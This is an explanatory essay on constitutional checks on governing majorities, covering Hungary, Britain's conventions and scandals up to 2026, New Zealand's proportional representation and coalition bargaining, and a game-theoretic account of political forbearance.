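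Hungary shows what can happen when a governing majority faces few vetoes. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can change the constitution without a referendum. The new majority soon restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws. It passed a new constitution in 2011 without opposition votes, enlarged the court and chose the new judges. It also rewrote the election law. In 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45% of the list vote.

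Hungary had stronger formal safeguards than Britain. Its court could strike down statutes, and amending its constitution required two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Both safeguards failed because one party won enough seats to change the rules that protected them. Labour's 63% of Commons seats in 2024 would have fallen short of two-thirds, but in Britain a simple majority is enough to change constitutional law.

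Fidesz also used the two-thirds rule to protect its own changes. It put many of them into "cardinal laws", which a later parliament could amend only with a two-thirds majority. After sixteen years in power, Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won a two-thirds majority of its own and could therefore undo what Fidesz had done. If Tisza had won a smaller majority, a rule meant to restrain governments would have protected Orbán's laws from the government that replaced him.

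The result supports the majoritarian claim that voters can remove a dominant party, even after it has changed the election law in its own favour. But doing so took four elections. Tisza's victory was large enough to give Magyar the same power over the constitution that Orbán had used, so restraint again depended heavily on how the governing party chose to behave.

Britain has seen nothing on the scale of Hungary, but some legal scholars see a resemblance in eleven Acts that Parliament passed between 2021 and 2023. They argue that these Acts gave the government more power over human rights and weakened those who could hold it to account, and that ministers left Parliament too little time or information to examine them properly. The Public Order Act 2023 created new protest offences. The Illegal Migration Act 2023 let ministers ignore interim orders from the European Court of Human Rights when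 removing people from the country. The Elections Act 2022 let the government issue a policy statement that the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, must take into account. Three parliamentary committees thought this power was unjustified or might damage the commission's independence and effectiveness.

The Elections Act comes closest to the Hungarian pattern, since it affects the body that supervises the government's own re-election. But the commission only has to take a government statement into account, which is much weaker than government control, and the Conservatives lost the next election heavily. All eleven Acts were chosen because Parliament's human rights committee had criticised them for expanding government power or weakening the courts' oversight of it, so they cannot show whether government power grew overall or whether earlier governments treated Parliament any better.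 The scholarship claims only a similarity to democratic erosion elsewhere and makes no judgement on British democracy as a whole.

British law also made these changes easier to reverse than Orbán's. One of the eleven Acts let ministers set minimum service levels during strikes, and the human rights committee had warned that it might interfere with the right to strike. Labour repealed that Act through the Employment Rights Act 2025, which needed only an ordinary majority.

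## Did proportional representation restrain New Zealand's governments?

New Zealand changed how it elects MPs in 1996 but left most of its constitution alone, so it is a good place to look for the effect of proportional representation by itself. The change ended six decades of single-party majorities. Most governments since have needed votes from other parties, and those parties have stopped some important measures. But they have also helped governments pass controversial laws in a day or two, and in 2020 one party won enough seats to govern without them.

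### How the vetoes disappeared

New Zealand's provinces had their own elected councils until Parliament abolished the provinces in the 1870s. The appointed upper house, the Legislative Council, lasted until the end of 1950. Governments could fill it with their supporters, and by the 1940s it seldom resisted a bill. Sidney Holland, the prime minister from the centre-right National Party, appointed a group of new members, nicknamed the "suicide squad", who voted to abolish it. A parliamentary committee later proposed a replacement, but Holland's government never created one. The Bill of Rights Act 1990 did not give the courts a veto over legislation.

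That left the House of Representatives, where one party or another won a majority of the seats at every election from 1935 to 1993, although no party won half the votes after 1951.

Geoffrey Palmer, a law professor, attacked this system in his 1979 book *Unbridled Power?*, joking that New Zealand had the fastest lawmakers in the West. His argument resembled Hailsham's. Ministers agreed a policy in Cabinet and then all had to support it. They formed a large bloc in the caucus, the private meeting of the governing party's MPs, and party discipline gave the caucus's decision a majority in the House. A small group could therefore make law quickly and with little scrutiny.

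Two elections helped his case. In 1978 Labour won 40.4% of the vote and 40 seats, while National won 39.8% and 51 seats. In 1981 Labour again came first in votes, by a much smaller margin, and National again won a majority of seats. Social Credit, a third party, won about a fifth of the vote that year but only two of the 92 seats.

Labour took office in 1984 with Palmer as deputy prime minister. Its finance minister, Roger Douglas, floated the currency, cut farm subsidies, introduced a sales tax and prepared state businesses for sale. Labour had campaigned on little of this. National won in 1990 after promising a gentler approach, but cut welfare benefits and weakened the trade unions. Many voters concluded that voting out a government did not change its policies. Hailsham had objected to governments that kept every promise, whereas these two had done things they had not promised.

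### A commission and three referendums

Palmer had set up a Royal Commission on the Electoral System, which reported in 1986. It recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), the system used in West Germany, and a referendum on adopting it. Neither main party wanted to give up its chance of governing alone, and Labour did not hold the referendum. In 1990 National, then in opposition, promised to hold one.

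The first referendum, in September 1992, was advisory. Nearly 85% of voters wanted to change the system, and about 70% of those who chose among four alternatives picked MMP. Turnout was only about 55%, so a binding vote followed with the 1993 general election. MMP won by 53.9% to 46.1%. In that election, National won a one-seat majority with 35% of the vote.

Voters got another chance to reject MMP in 2011, after five elections under it, and 57.8% chose to keep it.

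### How votes become seats

Each voter has two votes, one for a local MP and one for a party. The candidate with the most votes wins the local seat, called an electorate. The party vote decides how many of the 120 seats in a normal Parliament each party should have in total. A party qualifies for a share if it wins at least 5% of the party vote or at least one electorate. The Royal Commission had proposed a party-vote threshold of 4%.

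Officials divide the 120 seats among the qualifying parties in proportion to their party votes. They subtract the electorates a party has won from its share and fill the remaining seats from a list of candidates the party published before the election. If a party wins more electorates than its share, it keeps the extra seats, called an overhang, and Parliament grows.

The election of 7 November 2026 shows the whole calculation. *2026 Final Results by type* (Farrar, 2026) gives the party votes, and *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) gives the seats and the overhang.

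| Party | Party vote | Share of 120 seats | Overhang | Final seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National (centre-right) | 28.4% | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Labour (centre-left) | 29.9% | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Greens | 14.1% | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| ACT (free-market) | 10.5% | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| New Zealand First (nationalist) | 9.6% | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Opportunity (centrist) | 6.1% | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Te Pāti Māori (Indigenous rights) | 0.6% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
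| **Total** | | **120** | **10** | **130** |

Parties that did not qualify won 0.9%, which leaves 99.1%. Labour's share is therefore 29.9 ÷ 99.1 × 120, or about 36 seats. The law uses a slightly different rounding method, which gives the same result here. Te Pāti Māori won far less than 5% but qualified because it won five electorates.

The overhang affected who could govern. Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and Opportunity had 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, but without the overhang they would have had 61 of 120, a majority of one.

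### What changed after 1996

Election results became much more proportional. The Gallagher index of disproportionality fell from about 18 in 1993 to between 3 and 4 in 1996. The index was just under 3.5 in 2026, despite a record overhang.

Single-party majorities have almost disappeared since 1996. Some governments since then have been formal coalitions, in which two or more parties hold Cabinet posts. Others have been minority governments with a "confidence and supply" agreement, under which a smaller party supports the government on budgets and votes of confidence but bargains over other bills. National governed this way from 2008 to 2017.

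Smaller parties blocked policies that the largest governing party wanted. In 2013 two of National's support parties refused to back changes to the main principles of planning law, which left the government without the votes to pass them. In 2019 Jacinda Ardern's Labour government dropped a capital gains tax because New Zealand First, its coalition partner, would not support it. Under the old system neither government would have needed those votes.

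Larger parties can also refuse their partners' proposals. ACT wanted a law to redefine the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. National and New Zealand First agreed to support the bill only at its first stage and then helped defeat it by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025.

Select committees, the small groups of MPs who examine bills and hear evidence from the public, also became harder for a government to control. Proportional representation was only part of the cause, because Labour had already strengthened the committees in 1985 and arranged for them to examine nearly every bill. But parties hold committee seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the House, so after 1996 the main governing party often had no majority on a committee and had to negotiate over amendments.

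The effect of proportional representation on the pace of legislation is harder to judge. No government since 1996 has carried out an economic programme as large and sudden as those of 1984 to 1993, which suggests that coalition bargaining slows reform. However, the earlier governments had already made most of the changes that later reformers might have wanted. Individual bills can still pass very quickly.

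### Urgency

A government speeds up a bill by asking the House for urgency. If a majority agrees, the House sits longer and can take several stages of a bill one after another. It can also skip the select committee, so the public has no formal chance to comment. Urgency has ordinary uses, such as clearing a backlog or changing a tax before people can avoid it, so counting urgency motions would not by itself show how often governments escape scrutiny.

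A government without a majority needs another party's votes for urgency as well as for the bill, so coalition partners could stop it from misusing urgency, but they have often agreed to its use. In December 2008 National's new minority government used urgency to pass a bill without sending it to a committee. The bill let smaller employers dismiss new staff during a 90-day trial period. In December 2023 the new coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First used urgency to repeal Labour's laws on industry-wide pay agreements and on planning.

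The pay equity law of May 2025 is a more serious case. Women in jobs such as care work had been using the existing law to claim that employers underpaid them compared with men doing different work of similar value. The same coalition announced its changes on 6 May and passed them the next day, without select committee review. The new law made claims harder to bring and cancelled 33 already under way. The government later said the changes would save NZ$12.8 billion over four years.

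All three governing parties voted for the law. None used its power to insist that a committee examine the bill, and the people whose claims Parliament cancelled had no chance to give evidence first. Proportional representation had brought more parties into government, but they agreed on this issue.

### What Labour did with a majority

Labour won 65 of the 120 seats in 2020, according to *2020 General Election official results* (Times, 2020). It had about half the party vote, so its majority roughly reflected its support, unlike the result in 1978. No other party has won a majority on its own since New Zealand adopted proportional representation. For three years the government could pass any ordinary law without another party's votes.

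Labour used urgency that December to raise the top rate of income tax. New Zealand First could no longer block a capital gains tax, but Labour did not revive it, because Ardern had promised not to introduce one while she was leader.

The limits of this restraint became clear in November 2022. Under urgency, Labour and the Greens added a clause to a water services bill that would have required 60% of MPs to approve any future privatisation. New Zealand reserves such special majorities for a few basic electoral rules, and constitutional lawyers objected that an ordinary majority was trying to bind later Parliaments on a question of policy. Labour removed the clause within weeks because of the criticism, although it had the votes to keep it.

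### A law that two of the three parties seemed to dislike

The Regulatory Standards Act 2025 is an example of a small party, ACT, using coalition bargaining to get a law passed. The Act sets out principles for good lawmaking. According to International IDEA's *Regulatory Standards Act passes amid strong criticism* (2025), these include restrictions on taxation and on the taking of property. Lawmakers may depart from the principles but must explain why. Critics call the principles ideological, while ACT's leader, David Seymour, says they will make politicians admit what their laws cost people.

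National and New Zealand First had promised in their coalition agreements with ACT to pass the Regulatory Standards Bill, according to RNZ's *Controversial Regulatory Standards Bill passes third reading* (2025). When reporters pressed the National minister Tama Potaka on whether he supported the bill, he said only that he supported the coalition agreement. The Spinoff's *Underdog tale* (2025), an opinion piece, observes that both parties seemed to dislike the bill they had just helped pass by 68 votes to 55.

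A select committee received 159,000 written submissions on this bill and heard about 30 hours of oral evidence, RNZ reports. More than 98% of submissions opposed the bill. This shows that organised opposition could not break the agreement, though it does not measure public opinion, because people who write to a committee are not a representative sample. ACT had won 8.6% of the party vote in 2023.

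The Act is a weak example of abuse, however, because no court can enforce its principles and any later Parliament can repeal it by a simple majority, as Labour promised to do within 100 days of taking office. It makes ministers explain themselves, which does less immediate harm than a law that cancels people's existing claims.

### The deadlock of 2026

In the 2026 election the governing coalition won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour won more party votes than National but fewer seats. Similar reversals in 1978 and 1981 had let National govern alone, but in 2026 neither party could.

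Prime Minister Christopher Luxon of National had repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity, but after the final count he needed its seven seats, as well as those of both ACT and New Zealand First, for a majority. Opportunity demanded stronger climate policy and an end to bottom trawling, both of which ACT and New Zealand First opposed, according to WPXI's *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election leaves a new centrist party*. Chapman (2026), in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*, contrasts this with 2023, when National's manifesto was the basis of both coalition agreements.

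A coalition partner has more bargaining power if it can credibly join a government led by another party. New Zealand First chose Labour in 2017 even though National had more seats. In December 2026 a forum of Māori tribal leaders urged it to choose Labour again, in a four-party government with 70 seats, as The Straits Times reports in *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power*. Labour and New Zealand First had both ruled this out before the election, and Labour's leader said its position had not changed.

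Very few votes separated this deadlock from another term for the old coalition. National asked for recounts in two electorates and lost both. Labour's candidate won Hamilton East by 189 votes. According to Reuters' *New Zealand's Labour wins second recount in setback for National*, a National win there would have let the coalition govern without Opportunity. Luxon's ministers stayed on as a caretaker government while the parties negotiated. According to The Week's *New Zealand's deadlocked election*, that government could not make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency.

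### Is a coalition partner a veto point?

Legally, a coalition partner's power to block laws is not a formal veto. The political scientist George Tsebelis separates "institutional" veto players, which a constitution creates, from "partisan" ones, which depend on election results. He also argues that an extra veto player adds no restraint if it wants much the same as the others. The pay equity law fits this argument, since three parties passed it as easily as one could have.

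In practice, a coalition partner can block a bill as effectively as a second chamber could. Labour could not pass its capital gains tax without New Zealand First, and ACT could not pass its treaty bill without National. But a party can give up this power in exchange for something it wants more, as National and New Zealand First did when they promised ACT its Regulatory Standards Act. A party may also hesitate to block a bill if doing so could bring down the government and voters might blame that party for an early election. If one party wins a majority, it can pass bills without a partner's votes.

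When Palmer rewrote his book with his son Matthew in 1997, they called it *Bridled Power*. But by 2016 he was campaigning for a written constitution that would bind Parliament, which suggests he no longer thought changing the voting system was enough. The record since 1996 supports both judgements. Proportional representation has usually stopped one party from imposing its programme alone, but it does little to protect people whose interests no governing party wants to defend.

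## Why do politicians obey rules that no court enforces?

Politicians mostly obey constitutional conventions because they think they should, or because they expect their own party to punish them for breaking them. In recent British cases, fear of punishment seems to have mattered more. Conventions therefore give uneven protection, since a governing party's MPs care about some rules much more than others. Written codes and ethics advisers have not changed this much.

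### What makes a rule a convention?

A judge can order a minister to obey a law but not a convention. A habit differs from both because nobody is obliged to keep it up. For example, chancellors pose with a red box on budget day, but one who didn't would not break any rule.

A code is a written document that may record conventions alongside more routine instructions. Recording a convention there does not make it enforceable, and the government can often rewrite the code. In *Constitutional Conventions in Westminster Systems*, the political scientists Galligan and Brenton give the example of New Zealand, where the Cabinet approves its own manual at the first meeting of each new government. In 1999 Helen Clark's coalition amended the manual so that the smaller party could publicly disagree with Labour on certain matters.

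Some conventions matter more than others. Galligan and Brenton separate core conventions, such as the rule that a government needs the confidence of the elected house, from administrative ones, such as Cabinet secrecy. Ending Cabinet secrecy might make ministers less frank with each other, but it would not violate a democratic principle. They find that core conventions work predictably in all four countries. The two main exceptions are Australia in 1975, when the governor-general dismissed a prime minister, and Canada in 2008, when a minority government had Parliament suspended.

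The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed three questions to decide whether a convention exists. What are the precedents? Did the people involved believe a rule bound them? Is there a reason for the rule? He thought one precedent with a good reason might be enough, while a long run of precedents without a reason would usually prove nothing.

The duty to resign or seek an election after losing the confidence of the Commons easily passes the test for a constitutional convention. Stanley Baldwin resigned in January 1924, Ramsay MacDonald called an election that October, and James Callaghan called one in 1979 after losing a confidence vote by one. Callaghan clearly felt bound by the duty, since he announced his decision to the Commons as soon as he heard the result. The duty exists because a government's authority comes from the elected house.

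The Sewel convention, which calls for the devolved legislatures' consent to Acts on devolved matters, is harder to define because it applies only "normally". There is a good reason for it, since voters in Scotland and Wales elect legislatures to decide these matters. For almost twenty years after Lord Sewel, a minister, announced it in 1998, UK governments generally sought consent and respected a refusal. When they later legislated without consent, they usually argued that Brexit was not a normal situation. Jennings's questions therefore show that the convention exists but not how far it extends, and a government can get round it by claiming an exception.

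### What can a court do?

The Supreme Court of Canada used Jennings's questions in the Patriation Reference of 1981. Pierre Trudeau's government wanted the UK Parliament to make a last set of changes to Canada's constitution, including a charter of rights, and then give up its power to change it again. Eight of the ten provinces objected. The judges held by seven to two that the law did not require the provinces' consent, and by six to three that a convention required a substantial degree of it. They did not enforce the convention, so Trudeau could lawfully have gone ahead, but he could no longer claim to be following the constitution in full. He reopened negotiations and reached an agreement with every province except Quebec.

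The UK Supreme Court was more cautious in the first *Miller* case in 2017, which held that ministers could not start the process of leaving the European Union without an Act of Parliament. The devolved governments also wanted a say, and their argument looked strong because Parliament had written the Sewel convention into the Scotland Act 2016. The court decided that the Act merely recorded a political convention. Young (2018), in *Will Brexit change the UK constitution?*, notes that the judges would neither enforce the convention nor discuss its scope.

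According to Young, this worsened relations between London and the devolved governments. The Scottish and Welsh legislatures passed their own bills to preserve EU-derived law, and the Scottish Parliament refused consent to the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, but the UK Parliament passed it anyway. That December, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act had put much of the Scottish bill beyond the Scottish Parliament's powers. The UK government had therefore gained a legal advantage by going against the convention as the Scottish government understood it.

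### Law, fear and duty

That outcome fits poorly with the oldest explanation of why politicians obey conventions. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey argued that anyone who broke a convention would soon have to break the law. His main example was the rule that Parliament must meet every year. If a government ignored it, the annual Acts that authorised army discipline and some taxes would lapse, and officials who carried on enforcing them would be acting illegally.

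Dicey argued that politicians obey conventions because breaching them would eventually lead to breaking the law. This holds for a government that has lost the support of the Commons, because it cannot get money or renew expiring laws, but not for one with a majority, which can pass whatever Acts it needs. Many conventions can also be breached without leading anyone to break a law.

A second explanation is that politicians fear political punishment by voters, their party or other governments. For example, fear of a crisis protects the Scottish Parliament better than the clause that makes it permanent does. In *Not by design*, Philip Rycroft, the civil servant responsible for constitutional policy until 2019, points out that the UK Parliament could repeal that clause, but that abolishing the Scottish Parliament against Scottish opinion would cause a destructive constitutional crisis.

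Politicians may also obey from a sense of duty, because they accept the reason for a rule and would be ashamed to break it. Duty is usually hard to tell from fear, since both produce the same behaviour, but cases in which a politician has little to fear from breaking a rule help to separate them. Few English voters are likely to have noticed when Westminster legislated without Scottish consent, and governments started doing it once the convention got in the way of a policy they cared about. This suggests that they had previously obeyed the convention at least partly out of fear.

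### Good chaps and their critics

The best-known British account is that politicians obey these rules out of a sense of duty. Clive Priestley, a civil servant, coined the phrase "good chap theory of government" in 1985, and the historian Peter Hennessy made it famous. Under this theory, ministers, judges and officials know the limits of their powers and respect them even where those limits are unwritten. *Outside the system* (Esler, 2021) quotes Hennessy as calling the constitution "a state of mind" that needs "a sense of restraint all round". Hennessy applies the term "good chap" to women too, including Theresa May.

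By 2019 Hennessy thought the system was in trouble. In *Good Chaps No More?*, he and Blick argued that if people can no longer take good behaviour by senior politicians for granted, they cannot take the main constitutional principles for granted either. Their evidence was that a run of disputes after the 2016 Brexit referendum had drawn in the Cabinet, the civil service, Parliament, the judges, the devolved institutions and even the monarchy. They said they did not want to be alarmist. They called for an all-party process to agree a new settlement, perhaps a conference chaired by the Speaker like the one that preceded the extension of the vote in 1918, but did not draft a constitution themselves.

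Robert Saunders, a historian at Queen Mary University of London, argues in the magazine Prospect that the theory gets the past wrong. The Victorians did not trust their rulers. They grew up on stories of bad kings and the fall of the Roman Republic, and Lord Acton thought that the more power someone held, the more readily people should presume wrongdoing. In 1858, within a year of Lord Palmerston winning an election, MPs brought him down over what they saw as an authoritarian attack on political asylum. Conservatives later removed David Lloyd George partly because they feared he could stay in office for life. Saunders thinks there have always been bad chaps, but that MPs and voters no longer punish them.

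This is a better explanation than a decline in politicians' characters, which would be hard to measure anyway. But Saunders attributes the change mainly to attitudes, and party organisation must also have contributed. Palmerston faced MPs who changed sides easily, whereas the whips now give MPs strong reasons to stay loyal.

The writer Dan Davies, quoted in Roblog's *Was the green lantern a good chap?*, argues that the British system is protected partly by being "obviously fragile". Everyone knows that no formal mechanism will stop a rule-breaker, so the good chaps realise that they must join together and remove him. In a country with many checks and balances, such as the United States, people may wait for the system to protect itself, like bystanders at an accident who all assume that somebody else has called an ambulance. However, a British governing party can replace its leader in days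 by an internal vote, while removing a US president requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That difference alone could explain why Britain acts faster.

### The test of Boris Johnson

Boris Johnson's premiership tested all these explanations. He suspended Parliament in 2019 until the Supreme Court overruled him. In November 2020 his adviser on ministerial standards, Sir Alex Allan, found that the home secretary, Priti Patel, had bullied staff in breach of the Ministerial Code. Johnson kept her in her job, and Allan resigned. A year later the government ordered Conservative MPs to vote to halt the suspension of their colleague Owen Paterson, who had broken the rules on paid lobbying, and to redesign the disciplinary system. The government won the vote but backed down the next day after a public outcry. The Conservatives then lost Paterson's seat, which they had won by almost 23,000 votes.

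Hennessy gave up on Johnson at about this time. In an interview for Prospect's *Boris Johnson has killed off the “good chaps” theory of government* (2022), he said Johnson had more disdain for the constitution than any other prime minister. He feared that Johnson would refuse to resign even if it became clear that he had lied to Parliament about parties in Downing Street during the Covid lockdowns.

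Johnson refused to resign for several months. Police fined him in April 2022 for attending one of the gatherings. In June he won a confidence vote among Conservative MPs by 211 to 148, and the party then lost two by-elections in one day. On 5 July a former head of the Foreign Office publicly contradicted Downing Street's account of what Johnson had known about a complaint against Chris Pincher, whom he had made deputy chief whip. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, and Sajid Javid, the health secretary, resigned that evening. Dozens of junior ministers followed, and on 7 July Johnson announced that he would resign.

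Dicey's theory explains almost none of this, because the fine left Johnson in office and no law required him to leave. Duty may explain some of the resignations, though not Johnson's behaviour. Ministers had publicly repeated denials that turned out to be false, and several wrote about integrity in their resignation letters. But most of those who resigned had stayed with him through the Patel and Paterson affairs, when the party was still ahead in the polls or not far behind. The timing fits Saunders's complaint that MPs indulge a bad chap as long as he wins elections.

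Johnson's removal only partly supports Davies's argument. Conservative MPs removed him quickly once they began to act together, but that was almost three years after he had suspended Parliament. In early 2022 many of them said they would wait for the results of a police investigation and an official inquiry, which looks very like the bystander effect Davies expects in countries with more formal checks.

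Rycroft doubts that Johnson's fall showed the constitution working. He thinks Conservative MPs removed Johnson over his personal ethics and did not want to reverse what he had done to the constitution. His example is the Northern Ireland Protocol Bill, which would have let ministers break parts of the Brexit treaty. It completed its Commons stages after Johnson announced his resignation. Sunak's government dropped the bill the following year, but only after reaching a new deal with the EU. The episode suggests that a party will punish its prime minister more readily for embarrassing it than for breaching a constitutional principle when it supports the breach.

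### Would it help to write the rules down?

Hennessy concluded in 2022 that Britain should put some of its rules in writing, starting with laws on standards and on the appointment of watchdogs. The Ministerial Code, which sets out how ministers should behave, already covered much of this. But the prime minister issues the Code and decides whether a minister who breaks it should leave office. Rycroft points out that the Code cannot bind the prime minister. Under the Code, ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament should offer their resignation to the prime minister, so the rule doesn't work when the prime minister is the one accused.

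In November 2024 Keir Starmer's government strengthened the system by letting the independent adviser on ministerial standards open investigations without the prime minister's permission. In September 2025 the adviser, Sir Laurie Magnus, found that Angela Rayner, the deputy prime minister, had broken the Ministerial Code by underpaying tax on a flat, and she resigned. The Code therefore has some force against individual ministers when the prime minister is willing to lose them.

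Rules that no court enforces are weaker when breaking them suits the whole government. Ministers are supposed to announce their most important policies to Parliament before they tell the media, but under Starmer they repeatedly failed to do so. According to the chair of the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, each time the Speaker reprimanded ministers, they apologised or made excuses, then did it again a few weeks later. In *Government must comply with Ministerial Code or rewrite it*, the committee offered to help revise the rule if ministers would not follow it.

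In October 2025 Starmer also replaced the Committee on Standards in Public Life with an Ethics and Integrity Commission. The commission is responsible for the seven Nolan principles of public life, which include honesty, openness and accountability. It advises public bodies on codes of conduct and writes to the prime minister each year about the state of ethical standards, but it cannot punish anyone. In *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On*, its chief executive quotes a description of the Nolan principles as having "no formal sanctions" for a breach.

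### The Mandelson affair

The appointment of Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington tested these arrangements in 2026. Starmer chose Mandelson, a former Labour minister, in December 2024 and dismissed him nine months later, when new details emerged of his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Starmer told MPs that "full due process" had been followed.

The dates raise doubts about that. In *PM statement on the appointment of Peter Mandelson*, Starmer (2026) said he made his decision on 18 December and announced it on 20 December, three days before security vetting started. On 28 January the government's vetting agency recommended against giving Mandelson clearance, but Foreign Office officials granted it the next day. Starmer said nobody told him of the recommendation until April 2026, and he sacked the department's most senior official for keeping it from ministers.

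Starmer argued that political appointees were normally vetted after their appointment was announced, and two senior officials had told MPs the same. According to City AM's *Starmer blocks sleaze inquiry despite Tory and Labour pressure*, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, replied that the cabinet secretary had advised Starmer in November 2024 to complete the vetting first. The rules were loose enough for both sides to claim they were right about due process.

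The independent adviser, Magnus, could have investigated Starmer over Mandelson's appointment, but he turned down a Conservative request to do so in March 2026. He said the published papers indicated that "the relevant process for a political appointee was followed" (Bangla Mirror's *Ethics adviser rejects Tory call for inquiry into PM over Mandelson appointment* (2026)). Those papers also showed that officials had warned Starmer of a "general reputational risk" from the Epstein connection, according to *Tories call on Starmer’s ethics adviser to investigate Peter Mandelson ‘cover-up’* (Henrys, 2026). Magnus made his decision a month before the vetting recommendation came out. In July the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, which had much more evidence, concluded that officials had not followed the process and had left no audit trail of the decision.

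MPs could also have asked their Privileges Committee to investigate whether Starmer had misled them. They had referred Johnson to it in April 2022 without a vote, because too few Conservatives were willing to block the referral. The committee's 2023 report was so damaging that Johnson left the Commons before it came out. In April 2026 the government ordered Labour MPs to vote against an inquiry into Starmer, and they defeated the motion by 335 votes to 223. LabourList's *MPs reject opposition motion calling for inquiry into PM over Mandelson scandal* (2026) counted 15 Labour rebels and 53 absentees. In a YouGov poll, 61% of the public and 49% of Labour voters wanted an inquiry. Under the same procedure, each outcome depended on whether the prime minister's own MPs would protect him.

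The Commons had more success obtaining documents. In February 2026 it passed a humble address, a formal motion that requires the government to hand over papers. No court enforces these motions, but the government released more than 1,500 pages and was still publishing material on 26 November, when the third volume of the Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026) appeared. But Wingate reports in *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says* that the papers contained few messages from Starmer because he had set WhatsApp to delete them automatically.

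Starmer lost his job within three months of winning the vote in April. The affair contributed to the local election defeats that led to calls for him to resign, according to The Straits Times' *Mandelson appointment as US envoy ‘disastrous’ for Britain*. But the affair was only one of several reasons why Labour MPs stopped supporting him, so his departure is weak evidence that they were enforcing a rule about appointments.

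The affair did lead to some new rules. The government can no longer announce a diplomatic appointment before vetting is complete, and the Foreign Office will make its own checks on political candidates. Burnham inherited the rest of the programme when he took over in July. In October the chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that momentum had slowed. The commission has no powers of its own, so the chair could do little more than call for the prime minister's "personal leadership" (Ethics and Integrity Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*).

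The most ambitious proposal came from the Foreign Affairs Committee, which wanted to question political nominees for ambassador in public and have an unconditional veto over them. If Parliament put that veto into law, a decision left to the prime minister's judgement would become subject to a formal veto, although the governing party might still control it through its members on the committee. The government has agreed only to set up a working group on closer scrutiny. The details were still unsettled in late November, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026).

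## What happens when a party uses every power the law allows?

A party that uses its legal powers to the full usually provokes its rivals into doing the same, and both then have less reason to hold back. Whether Boris Johnson stayed in office depended on his own MPs, but a governing party also has to consider its opponents, who may one day hold the powers it is using to the full. That prospect restrains a party only if it expects to lose office at some point and thinks it could tolerate the loss.

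### Lawful but unfair

Constitutional hardball means using lawful powers in ways that break shared understandings about how they should be used. The term comes from *Constitutional Hardball* (2004) by the American legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who applied it to actions that are almost certainly lawful but "in some tension with existing pre-constitutional understandings", the assumptions politicians normally take for granted. Those who play hardball believe that losing would set their cause back badly, perhaps for good.

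Tushnet linked hardball to moments when a party sees a chance to remake the constitutional order. Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, drop that condition. They count as hardball any act that strains a convention for partisan ends, and any unusually aggressive attempt to change what the constitution means. In one of their examples, Senate Republicans refused in 2016 to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee. The Senate had no clear legal duty to consider him, but by long custom it considered such nominees within a reasonable time.

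In Britain in 1969, Labour stood to lose seats under new constituency boundaries drawn by an independent commission. The home secretary, James Callaghan, had a legal duty to put the boundaries before Parliament. He did so, and Labour MPs voted them down on his advice, but the party still lost the 1970 election.

Hardball differs from illegality because judges generally cannot stop it. It also differs from ordinary tough politics, such as harsh speeches or heavy pressure from the whips, which leaves the rules of competition unchanged. A government can break the law without playing hardball. Fishkin and Pozen think some of the Obama administration's surveillance may have been unlawful, but nobody accused the administration of using it to cheat its political opponents.

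Politicians can also wear a norm down slowly while claiming to follow it. Chafetz and Pozen (2018), in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, call this "decomposition" and contrast it with open defiance. US senators once used the filibuster, a way of blocking a vote by prolonging debate, only as a last resort. By the early 2000s they used it routinely, though both parties still condemned its "excessive" use. Politicians may stretch what a norm requires, as the senators did. They may also claim that it does not apply to them or that circumstances justify an exception. UK governments have relied on the word "normally" in the Sewel convention to claim such exceptions.

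Chafetz and Pozen argue that the slow decomposition of norms can be more dangerous than open defiance because it attracts less attention and so less resistance. British experience partly supports this. The government's attempt to rescue Owen Paterson collapsed in a day, whereas legislating without devolved consent attracted little attention in England. But their argument depends on conditions that include fair elections, a strong press and power spread across several institutions. Power is less widely spread in Britain than in the United States, so open defiance by a British government with a majority might succeed more easily.

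### Why hold back at all?

Forbearance, the opposite of hardball, means choosing not to use a legal power to the full because doing so would damage the system. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt made the idea well known in their 2018 book *How Democracies Die*. As The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Completely uncharted territory’* explains, they pair it with "mutual toleration", under which parties accept each other as legitimate rivals. The two norms support each other. A passage reprinted in LitCharts' *How Democracies Die* warns that politicians who see losing as a catastrophe will be tempted to abandon forbearance, and that their hardball then makes the other side look like a real threat.

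Game theory can show when self-interest alone is enough to keep parties restrained. Suppose two parties face each other repeatedly, each time choosing whether to hold back. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the first party's listed before its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival plays hardball |
|---|---|---|
| **Party holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Party plays hardball** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

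In a single round, hardball pays better whatever the rival does. Repetition changes this if each party threatens permanent retaliation, which means that it holds back until the other plays hardball once and then never holds back again. Let δ be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1. Permanent restraint is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Exploiting the rival once, followed by hardball on both sides for ever, is worth

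5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A party that breaks the norm gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it has reason to keep the norm only if it cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

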